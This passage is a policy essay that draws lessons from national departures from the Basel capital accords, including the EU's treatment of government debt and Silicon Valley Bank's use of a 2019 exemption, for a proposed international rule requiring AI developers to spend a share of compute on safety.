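The Basel accords have no legal force until governments write them into law, and many governments have changed them in the process. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the United States "largely compliant" with the third accord and the European Union "materially non-compliant". Among other departures, the European rules required less capital for loans to small businesses and exempted some derivatives.

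European banks could also treat the debt of every EU government as risk-free. In 2012 Greece imposed losses of more than half the face value on private holders of its bonds, including banks that had not been required to hold any capital against them.

In 2019 American regulators let all but the largest banks ignore certain unrealised losses on bonds when calculating their capital. Silicon Valley Bank used this exemption. It had put much of its customers' money into government-backed securities with low risk weights, which lost value as interest rates rose. It collapsed in March 2023 while reporting capital well above the minimum.

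Some countries went the other way. Switzerland, whose largest banks were very big relative to its economy, set stricter requirements than the common text.

An international safety share could start the same way, with a published standard that each government enforces at home. The Basel experience suggests this is possible without a formal treaty. It also suggests that governments would weaken the definitions to help industries they favoured, even if they all kept the same headline percentage. The committee's published assessments at least made these differences visible. For AI, outside reviewers would need enough access to see how each country classified its developers' research.

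Bank supervisors can compare loans with later losses and, after enough years, learn which risk weights were too low. Nobody can learn which AI safety work was worth more in the same way, because there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

Capital also protects depositors when a bank misjudges a loan, because it absorbs the loss whatever the cause of the mistake. Spending 25% of its compute on safety gives a developer no reserve to pay for an accident its researchers fail to prevent. A rule requiring developers to hold money or insurance against damage from their models would be closer to bank capital. It would help compensate victims of an ordinary accident, but no realistic reserve could cover the worst catastrophes that supporters of a safety share have in mind.
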